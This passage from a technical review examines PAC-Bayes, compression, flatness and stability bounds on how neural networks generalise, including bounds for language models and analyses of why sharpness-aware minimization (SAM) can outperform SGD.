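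Flatness may help indirectly, since Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had argued that weights at a flat minimum need fewer digits. A network that tolerates coarse rounding is flat in that sense. But the bound of Lotfi and colleagues contains neither noise nor curvature, and its code describes a network trained to be compressible, so it does not measure how flat the minimum of an ordinarily trained network is.

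### Bounds for language models

Compression bounds are difficult to apply to language models for two reasons. First, the usual loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit. Researchers solve this with prediction smoothing, which mixes a small uniform probability into every prediction. Second, successive tokens (words or parts of words) in a text are not independent. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), the first informative bounds for large language models treated whole documents as examples, and later ones used inequalities for dependent sequences to count individual tokens. The first bounds relied on SubLoRA, which, according to *Bound to Disagree*, combines training in a random subspace with low-rank changes to the weights.

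For a model trained on $D$ tokens with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the 2025 bound is roughly

$$\text{loss on new text}\ \le\ \text{training loss}+C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,\qquad C\approx\frac{L(h)\ln2}{D},$$

where $\Sigma$ depends on how much the loss varies. What matters is the number of bits per training token. Compute-optimal training, which aims for the lowest loss at a given computing cost, uses about 20 tokens per weight. If the code takes a fixed number of bits per weight, $C$ is then the same for models of every size.

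For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 32 bits per weight, the term $C\ln V$ alone is 12.0 nats per token, more than the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess. Leaving out $\Sigma$, rounding the weights to 4 bits, as in the 2025 bound, reduces the whole gap to about 2.0 nats, and one bit per weight would reduce it to about 0.64 nats.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) get close to one bit per weight for compute-optimal models. Their code describes how to repeat the training of a model instead of listing its weights. At each step, the model being compressed, called the student, generates many candidate batches of text. A teacher model trained on real text determines which one the student trains on next, and the code records only the index of that batch. A receiver with the same random seed and initial student can regenerate the chosen batches and repeat the training exactly, without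 the teacher.

If $P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the student's and teacher's distributions over batches at step $t$, the total length is about

$$\sum_t\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)$$

bits, with the divergence measured in bits. When the two models agree, almost any candidate will do and the index costs almost nothing. The length depends on how much the student learns from the teacher, and the number of weights does not enter it directly.

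In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, larger models reached the same loss with shorter codes. The number of bits per weight fell as compute-optimal models grew, so the bound became tighter with size. For models with billions of weights, it was tighter than the bound from 4-bit rounding, even when they assumed that rounding would not increase the loss. The bound also reflected overfitting. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing, and the bound was lowest after about one pass through the data.

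These results are the strongest evidence that a PAC-Bayes bound need not get worse as a network grows. They do not depend on flatness in weight space, because the code includes neither weight noise nor curvature.

### Problems that a fixed prior cannot handle

PAC-Bayes bounds also have limits that no choice of prior can overcome. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, consider one of the simplest learning problems. Each input is a whole number, and the correct answer is $-1$ up to some unknown threshold and $+1$ above it. Any method that picks a threshold consistent with its examples needs fewer than 50 examples to get its error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large the numbers are.

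"A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework" proves that PAC-Bayes cannot explain why one-dimensional threshold classifiers are learnable. For every learning algorithm, number of examples and value $N$, there is a data source that some threshold classifies perfectly, but for which, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior exceeds $N$ or the posterior's error exceeds 25%. This holds for every fixed prior, including one designed with full knowledge of the data source.

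A simple algorithm shows where the divergence comes from. Suppose that inputs are uniform between 1 and $10^{45}$, the true threshold is in the middle, and the algorithm returns the largest input labelled $-1$ among 50 training examples. It gets only about 2% of new inputs wrong, but the number it returns varies over a range of about $2\times10^{43}$ values, and no prior can give much probability to each of them. Even with the best prior, the divergence averages about 101 nats, and 100 nats are enough to make the bound vacuous for 50 examples.

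Rounding the threshold to one of 1,000 evenly spaced values would solve the problem here, with a divergence of at most 6.9 nats. Livni and Moran note that a similar fix exists whenever the distribution of inputs is known in advance. The difficult distribution in their theorem therefore depends on the algorithm, and constructing it requires an enormous range of inputs. The theorem guarantees only that the number of examples PAC-Bayes needs grows at least as fast as $\log^*n$, the number of times one has to take the logarithm of the range $n$ to bring it down to 1 or below, which is 5 for $n = 10^{45}$. The theorem also does not cover priors learned from part of the data. If an algorithm trains on half the examples and uses the result as both prior and posterior, the divergence is zero.

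Nagarajan and Kolter describe a limit that is closer to deep learning in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019). Uniform convergence means that training and population loss are close for all the networks under consideration at once. Using a linear classifier as an example, they show that bounds based on uniform convergence can fail even when they consider only the networks that SGD finds.

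Suppose each input has a small part $yu$ that reveals the label $y$, with $\|u\|_2^2=0.005$, and a noise part with 10,000 dimensions and a length of about 1. The algorithm starts with zero weights and adds $y_ix_i$ for each of 100 training examples. On a new example, the informative part contributes $100\times0.005=0.5$ to the score for the correct answer. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the classifier is almost always right.

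If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the new training set is exactly as likely as the original. But the weights still contain the original noise, which now contributes about $-1$ to each score. The total is about $-0.5$, so the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. A uniform bound must cover this combination of a good classifier and a training set on which it fails completely, so it can't be much below 1.

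The example also affects PAC-Bayes bounds with fixed priors, because the theorem holds for every posterior at once. A posterior concentrated on this classifier has an error of about 100% on the reversed set and about 0.00003% on new data. With 100 examples, the theorem can hold for this posterior only if the divergence is nearly 1,500 nats, and a divergence of 200 nats would already make the bound vacuous.

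Dziugaite and colleagues answer with a modified version of the example in which the step size falls as $1/t$. For some settings, even the best prior that does not use the training data gives a vacuous bound on average. A prior that uses the first 24 of 100 examples gives a bound of about 0.15, because those examples account for 98% of the variance that noise adds to the weights. The variance from example $t$ is proportional to $1/t^2$, so the early examples contribute the most.

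Compression can also avoid the problem in Nagarajan and Kolter's example. Setting the 10,000 noise weights to zero leaves a classifier that is always right and much easier to describe, but the resulting bound applies only to this pruned classifier, not to the original. Dziugaite and colleagues note that most attempts to obtain informative PAC-Bayes bounds for SGD-trained networks fail at the corresponding step of removing the noise from the posterior.

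### What the bounds certify

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) makes the same criticism of the literature in general. Most non-vacuous bounds apply to networks with random weights, and those based on compression need not hold for the original network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) stresses that bounds for single networks do exist, but in the compression results above they apply to the compressed network.

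| Method | Data | Number of weights | Bound | Test error | Network that the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised posterior (Dziugaite and Roy) | MNIST, two classes | 471,000 | 16.1% | 3.4% | Noisy, after further training |
| Learned prior (Dziugaite and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 270,000 | about 23% | about 20% | Noisy, trained on the bound |
| Learned prior (Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 13 million | 16.7% | 14.8% | Noisy, trained on the bound |
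| Pruning and rounding (Zhou and colleagues) | ImageNet | – | 96.5% | – | Compressed |
| Random subspace (Lotfi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | – | 58.2% | – | Compressed |
| Requential coding (Qiu and colleagues) | Web text | Billions | Training loss plus at least 0.64 nats per token, by our estimate | – | Student trained on the teacher's selections |

(A dash means that the table gives no figure.)

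There appears to be no published PAC-Bayes value for a network trained with SAM. It would be informative to compare such a value with one for an SGD network, using the same kind of prior and no further training. If SAM's minima tolerate wider noise without lying further from the prior's centre, the SAM network should get the lower bound. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (2026), the most recent theory of SAM, bounds the expected generalisation gap of shallow networks trained with SAM, using the distance from the initial weights and the training loss. Its results describe the rate at which this gap shrinks with more data and longer training, but do not give an error rate for a particular network.

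## Flatness bounds without an explicit parameter count

Some bounds include a measure of flatness but not the parameter count $k$, though they can still depend on $k$ implicitly. Their usefulness depends on whether the quantity that replaces $k$ is small for trained networks.

In an early example, Yang, Sun and Roy (2019), in *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes*, measured flatness by how much networks drawn from $Q$ disagree on the training examples. Let $e_i$ be the probability that such a network gets example $i$ wrong. For any $c>0$ and $0<h<1$ fixed in advance, they prove that with high probability

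$$\mathbb E_Q[L_{\mathcal D}]\le\mathbb E_Q[L_S]+\frac cn\sum_{i=1}^n\left[e_i(1-e_i)+h^2e_i^2\right]+\frac{4}{C'n}\left[3\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac1\delta+5\right],$$

where $C'=2h^4c/(1+16h^2c)$. If every draw gets the same 10% of examples wrong, the average of $e_i(1-e_i)$ is zero. If each example goes wrong in 10% of draws, it is 0.09.

The bound contains neither $k$ nor the curvature, but its constants are large. Since $C'$ is always below 1/8, the bound multiplies the divergence by more than $96/n$. With 50,000 examples, it is vacuous once the divergence reaches 521 nats. The smallest divergence in the table of Dziugaite and Roy's networks was 5,144 nats.

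### Gradients as a measure of flatness

Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues (2025), in *A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima*, measure flatness by the size of the loss gradient around the trained weights. Where the gradient stays small, the loss hardly varies between draws from $Q$. The Poincaré inequality expresses this precisely. A distribution $Q$ satisfies it with constant $c_Q$ if, for every suitably smooth function $f$,

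$$\mathrm{Var}_{v\sim Q}[f(v)]\le c_Q\,\mathbb E_{v\sim Q}\|\nabla f(v)\|_2^2.$$

For a Gaussian with noise $\sigma$ on every weight, $c_Q=\sigma^2$ in any number of dimensions.

They also assume that, for some constant $C$,

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D}\big[(\mathbb E_Q[\ell(v,z)])^2\big]\le C\,\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathbb E_Q[\ell(v,z)],$$

where $z$ is a new example. A loss between 0 and $C$ always meets this condition, and some unbounded losses do too. Their Theorem 6 then holds for any non-negative loss and any number $b$ between 0 and $2/C$ fixed in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

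$$\mathbb E_Q[L_{\mathcal D}]\le\frac{1}{1-bC/2}\left(\mathbb E_Q[L_S]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{bn}\right)+\frac{b\,c_Q}{2-bC}\,\mathbb E_{z}\,\mathbb E_Q\|\nabla\ell(v,z)\|_2^2.$$

The proof starts from a PAC-Bayes inequality that contains the squared-loss term $\frac b2\mathbb E_z\mathbb E_Q[\ell^2]$. For each example, the average of $\ell^2$ over $Q$ is the variance of $\ell$ plus the square of its mean. The Poincaré inequality bounds the variance by the gradient term, and the condition with $C$ bounds the squared mean by a multiple of the population loss. Moving that multiple to the left side of the inequality gives the theorem.

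With $b=1/C$ and equal Gaussian noise, the bound becomes

$$2\,\mathbb E_Q[L_S]+\frac{2C\,(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta))}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{C}\,\mathbb E_z\,\mathbb E_Q\|\nabla\ell(v,z)\|_2^2.$$

Near a minimum of a log-likelihood loss, the average squared gradient is close to the trace of the Hessian, so the last term is similar to expected sharpness. The bound also passes the earlier test of splitting each weight into $r$ equal parts. If the noise variance is also divided by $r$, the gradient term stays the same, and so does the divergence when $P$ and $Q$ have equal width.

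But the gradient term is not what removes $k$. For a loss between 0 and 1, $\ell^2\le\ell$, and the inequality at the start of the proof directly gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[L_{\mathcal D}]\le2\,\mathbb E_Q[L_S]+\frac{2\,(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta))}{n},$$

with neither $k$ nor a gradient. Compared with this, Theorem 6 multiplies the divergence term by $C$ and adds the gradient term. Flatness can therefore improve the bound for a given $Q$ only as far as $C$ is below 1.

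Haddouche and colleagues measured $C$ for a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using test images and noise of standard deviation 0.0001. $C$ fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 during training, so the condition held with a useful constant. By our count, the network has only about 7,800 weights, far fewer than the 60,000 training images, so the result is weak evidence about networks with more weights than examples. At this noise level, the average squared gradient would have to be 450,000 to add even 0.01 to the bound.

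The divergence remains the main problem, and Haddouche and colleagues describe it as generally uncontrolled. For WideResNet-28-10 at SAM's noise level, the divergence is 3,868 nats per training image. With $C=0.45$, the divergence term alone is about 3,500. This term is larger than in the SAM bound because it has no square root. Removing the square root helps only when the divergence is small compared with $n$.

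The gradient term also depends on the unknown data distribution. A second theorem replaces it with gradients on the training examples, assuming a limit on how fast the gradient changes with the weights. This limit appears in the bound and may be large for a deep network.

### When gradients control the divergence

For a Gibbs posterior, gradients also bound the divergence. This posterior multiplies the prior density of each weight vector $v$ by $e^{-\gamma L_S(v)}$ and normalises the result. A larger $\gamma$ concentrates the posterior on weights with low training loss.

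The argument uses a log-Sobolev inequality, which is stronger than a Poincaré inequality. It bounds the entropy of $f^2$, a measure of how unevenly $f^2$ is spread, by the average squared gradient of $f$. If $f^2$ is the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density, this entropy is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. The logarithm of the ratio is $-\gamma L_S$ plus a constant, so its gradient is $-\gamma\nabla L_S$. For a Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$, this gives

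$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\frac{\gamma^2s^2}{2}\,\mathbb E_Q\|\nabla L_S(v)\|_2^2.$$

For a loss between 0 and 1, Haddouche and colleagues obtain

$$\mathbb E_Q[L_{\mathcal D}]\le2\left(\mathbb E_Q[L_S]+\frac{\gamma^2s^2}{2n}\,\mathbb E_Q\|\nabla L_S(v)\|_2^2+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

This bound contains no separate divergence and no $k$, only the training loss and its gradient.

The gradient bound on the divergence can still depend on $k$ through $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, as a quadratic loss shows. Suppose the prior is centred at the minimum, $\gamma s^2=100$, and the loss over a million weights has curvature 1 in 100 directions and $10^{-6}$ in the rest. The bound is then about 4,950 nats, almost all of it from the 100 steep directions, while the exact divergence is 181 nats. For steep directions, the bound is about $\frac12\gamma s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, so it grows in proportion to the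 curvature, whereas the exact divergence grows only logarithmically.

SGD and SAM return a single weight vector, not a draw from a Gibbs posterior. Haddouche and colleagues also prove a bound for single networks. It replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. This bound contains the difference between the training and population gradients. They cite an estimate of order $k\sqrt T\ln T/n$ for the square of this difference after $T$ SGD updates, so the bound again depends explicitly on the parameter count $k$.

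### Comparison with a network built by hand

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, study functions of a bit string that are weighted sums of $\omega$ parities. Each parity indicates whether the number of ones among $D$ chosen bits is even. They construct a small transformer that computes the function exactly, and analyse it instead of measuring the trained network. The constructed transformer has squared norm at most $N$ and Hessian trace at most $2G$, where $G$ is of order $\omega D^3$.

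The main assumption concerns the trained network, which must fit the training data exactly. Its norm must be no larger than that of the constructed network, and neither must its Hessian trace, averaged over Gaussian noise. Lintilhac and Shaikh call this domination. It allows them to put the constructed network's values into the PAC-Bayes bound for equal widths:

$$\mathbb E_\nu[L_{\mathcal D}(w+\nu)]\le\sigma^2\left(G+\tfrac12R(\sigma)\right)+2\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma^2}{2n}\left(\frac{N}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}.$$

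Here $R(\sigma)$ is the extra curvature that noise can introduce, and $\Sigma$ limits how much the squared-error loss varies between examples.

The unperturbed trace and the norm depend on $\omega$, $D$ and the string length, but not directly on the parameter count $k$. $R(\sigma)$ does depend on $k$, because the proof bounds the extra curvature by its largest value in any direction times the squared length of the noise, which is $k\sigma^2$ on average. In the semi-analytic version of the bound, Lintilhac and Shaikh replace this estimate with a measurement on the constructed network.

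Their example has ten two-bit parities on 20-bit strings. They report that the semi-analytic bound is non-vacuous with 8,192 training examples, while the fully analytic one needs about 2 billion. That is roughly 1,900 times the number of possible inputs, since only about a million 20-bit strings exist.

Whether the semi-analytic bound is informative depends on the scale of the loss. With a million examples, the bound is 0.327, or 0.239 without the measured term, compared with 1.01 for a bound based only on norms. The 0.239 part scales as $n^{-1/3}$, so it is about 1.19 at 8,192 examples. In the training experiments, the target functions were scaled to variance 1, so always predicting the mean gives a squared error of 1.

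These values also assume $\Sigma=0.01$, the lower end of the range that Lintilhac and Shaikh measured on validation data for trained networks. At the upper end, 0.1, the 1.19 becomes 5.5. The PAC-Bayes proof also requires the condition on $\Sigma$ to hold for networks drawn from the prior. Their weights and predictions are close to zero, so their loss varies about as much as the squared target. With $\Sigma=1$, the bound would be about 26.

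The domination assumption has some support, since the trained networks had a norm and a Hessian trace about a hundred times smaller than the constructed ones. But Lintilhac and Shaikh acknowledge that training on a weighted sum of loss, norm and trace does not guarantee domination, because it could produce a larger norm in exchange for a smaller trace. They trained their networks with weight decay and dropout, not SAM, so the experiments do not show that SAM makes domination more likely.

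### Whether the flattest networks generalise

*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) examines whether the flattest exact fits generalise when rescaling can change the trace. It studies multi-index models, in which the correct answer depends on only a few directions of the input. The inputs are Gaussian with $d$ components, there are $n=d$ examples, and the network has one hidden layer with $q\ge n$ units and no biases.

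Choosing the scale of each hidden unit to minimise the trace removes the effect of rescaling. For ReLU units with incoming weights of length 1 and output weights $a_j$, the lowest trace is then of order $\sqrt d\sum_j|a_j|$. Under assumptions about the hidden units, every exact fit provably has a trace of at least order $\sqrt d$. Fits whose hidden units are nearly perpendicular to the relevant directions have a trace at least $\sqrt n$ times larger, apart from constants and logarithms, which is a factor of about 224 for 50,000 examples. Rescaling therefore cannot make these bad networks as flat as the flattest exact fits.

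Another theorem guarantees that the excess population loss shrinks with $n$ if every output weight is at most about a constant divided by $q$. It also requires almost noiseless labels that a small network can approximate closely. For $n=500$ and $q=5{,}000$, the sizes in the paper's experiments, and labels of order 1, the noise would have to be below about 0.0006, ignoring constants.

In the experiments, they fixed the hidden weights at various angles to the relevant directions and chose the output weights that gave the lowest trace. The flattest networks usually had low test error, except when a single direction determined the answer and both the target and the network used ReLU, or when the target was too complicated for one hidden layer.

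Vardhan and colleagues state a more important limitation than these exceptions. Their results hold for one network at a time, not for all networks at once. Covering all networks would require a union bound, the step that introduced the parameter count into the simplest generalisation bounds.

A short construction shows this gap. With as many Gaussian inputs as dimensions, the inputs are linearly independent, so for each training input $x_i$ we can find a ReLU unit that is active on $x_i$ and inactive on all other training inputs. Let $z_i$ be the unit's value at $x_i$. Giving each unit the output weight $y_i/z_i$ makes the network fit every label $y_i$. The unit contributes $z_i^2+y_i^2\|x_i\|_2^2/z_i^2$ to the trace before averaging, and minimising over $z_i$ gives $2|y_i|\,\|x_i\|_2$. No exact fit can have a smaller contribution from that example, so this network is among the flattest exact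 fits. On a new input, however, about half the units are active, and if the labels are positive, their summed outputs give a prediction that is far too large.

The theorems do not cover this network, because its hidden weights depend on the training inputs. Trained hidden weights also depend on the training inputs, so a guarantee for trained networks needs a further condition on those weights.

### Stability in place of PAC-Bayes

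Algorithmic stability offers a way to analyse SAM itself. An algorithm is stable if removing one training example hardly changes the weights it returns. Let $w_T$ be the weights after $T$ updates and $w_T^{(i)}$ the weights after the same training without example $i$. On-average stability is the expected distance

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big\|w_T-w_T^{(i)}\big\|_2.$$

Since $w_T^{(i)}$ does not depend on example $i$, its expected loss on that example equals its expected loss on a new one. If each example's loss is $C_1$-Lipschitz in the weights, the expected generalisation gap is at most $2C_1$ times the distance above. This argument does not use a prior, noise or a KL divergence.

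*Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* applies it to networks with one hidden layer of $q$ units, smooth activations and two classes. Only the hidden weights change in training. The theorem assumes that weights with training loss at most $\varepsilon$ exist within distance $g(\varepsilon)$ of the starting weights, and that $q$ is at least of order $g(\varepsilon)^4$. For SAM with full-batch gradients and $\varepsilon\le1/T$, the result is

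$$\mathbb E[L_{\mathcal D}(w_T)-L_S(w_T)]\le O\!\left(\frac{g(\varepsilon)^2}{n}+\frac1T\right).$$

The bound depends on the distance $g(\varepsilon)$ instead of the number of parameters $k$ because the network divides its output by $\sqrt q$. This scaling keeps the output's gradient bounded at any width and shrinks its Hessian as $1/\sqrt q$, so the loss of a very wide network is almost convex. If a straight boundary separates the two classes with a margin, $g(\varepsilon)$ grows only with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and with $T$ proportional to $n$ the generalisation gap is of order $1/n$ up to logarithmic factors.

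The constants are still large. With tanh units, logistic loss, inputs of length 1, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 updates, the stated value of $g$ is 184, and the width condition requires about 1.2 trillion hidden units. For 50,000 examples, the constants in the proof bound the gap by 14.8, while a network that gives both classes equal probability has a logistic loss of 0.69.

The condition on SAM's radius is more revealing. In the proof, the expected distance between the two runs is at most

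$$\frac{e\eta C_1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E[L_S(w_t)]+2e\eta\rho BT,$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the curvature. The radius appears only in the second term, which increases the bound. To keep that term small, the theorem requires $\rho\le1/(\eta T^2)$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 updates, this is $10^{-7}$, or 500,000 times smaller than the usual 0.05. At the usual radius, $\eta\rho T$ would be 50 even before multiplying by the constants.

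At the permitted radius, SAM is almost the same algorithm as gradient descent. Perturbing the weights by $\rho$ changes a gradient by at most $B\rho$, so the extra movement over the whole run is at most $\eta B\rho T\le B/T$, up to a constant factor. The bound is lowest at $\rho=0$, which is ordinary gradient descent, so it cannot explain any advantage of SAM. The paper acknowledges that its bounds do not fully explain why SAM often does better than gradient descent or SGD.

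A version of the theorem for SAM on single examples allows a larger radius, up to the distance from initialisation divided by $T$, but requires a learning rate of order $1/T$. With the stated constants and logistic loss, this limits the total change in any output during training to 1/4. A network whose outputs start at zero can then lower its training loss only from 0.69 to about 0.58, so the theorem guarantees a small generalisation gap for networks that have learned very little.

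### A setting where SAM does better than SGD

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, prove that the two algorithms generalise differently on artificial images. Each image consists of patches with $d$ components. One patch contains a fixed signal vector $\mu$, multiplied by $+1$ or $-1$ according to the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise that differs between images. A fraction $p$ of the labels are wrong. A network with one layer of ReLU filters can classify new images only if it learns the signal, but it can also fit the training images by memorising their noise.

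For a fixed number of patches and a fixed noise level, the test error after SGD depends on $n\|\mu\|_2^4/d$. The test error comes close to $p$, the lowest possible, if this ratio is above one constant, and is at least $p+0.1$ if the ratio is below a smaller constant, although the training loss is close to zero in both cases. With SAM followed by SGD, the test error comes close to $p$ at a signal strength that need not grow with $d$, except by logarithmic factors. For SGD alone, raising $d$ from 1,000 to 20,000 roughly doubles the signal strength needed.

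The explanation is that SAM's uphill step can stop a filter from learning noise, and it does not involve flat minima. Suppose a filter responds with 0.1 to both the signal patch and the noise patch of an image, and learning from either patch would help to fit the label. The noise has 10,000 components and length 100, the signal has length 5, and the two are perpendicular. SAM's uphill step moves the filter against the sum of the two patches, which is mostly noise. A step of length 0.01 lowers the response to the noise by 1.0 and the response to the signal by 0.0025. The ReLU then outputs zero on the noise but stays active on the signal, so the second gradient updates the filter using only the signal.

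The radius in this theorem stays fixed during training. As $d$ grows, it falls as $1/\sqrt d$ if the other quantities do not change. In experiments with 20 training examples, up to 20,000 dimensions and a radius of 0.03, the results agreed with the theory. But the theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$. For 50,000 images, that would mean patches with about 2.5 billion components.

The timing also differs from what Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed on real images, where SAM's benefit depended on using it late in training. In the theorem, SAM acts early, before the network has memorised noise, and SGD then finishes training without losing the benefit. Chen and colleagues therefore identify one way SAM can help, but probably not the main one for ordinary image classifiers.

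### How the results compare

The table compares the results by the networks they cover, the perturbation size, whether one can compute a value, and whether they prove an advantage for SAM.

| Result | Networks and data | Perturbation | Computable value | Advantage for SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Any classifier | Any $Q$ | Yes, given the divergence | No |
| Haddouche and colleagues | General, with conditions on the loss and $Q$ | Any Gaussian noise | Partly, because some constants depend on the data source | No |
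| Lintilhac and Shaikh | Small transformers, sparse functions of bits | Gaussian noise | Yes, under the domination assumption | No |
| Vardhan and colleagues | One hidden layer, Gaussian inputs | None, uses the Hessian trace | No, only rates | No |
| *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* | One very wide hidden layer, two classes | SAM's step, with $\rho\le1/(\eta T^2)$ for full batches | Only if $g$ is known | No |
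| Chen and colleagues | One layer of filters, artificial images | SAM's step, fixed radius | No, only thresholds | Yes |

The two most general results still contain the KL divergence, so at SAM's noise level they are as vacuous for a large network as the original bound. The others avoid this by restricting the network or the data. Only Chen and colleagues prove that SAM generalises better than SGD, and their proof follows individual filters through training instead of bounding the error by flatness.
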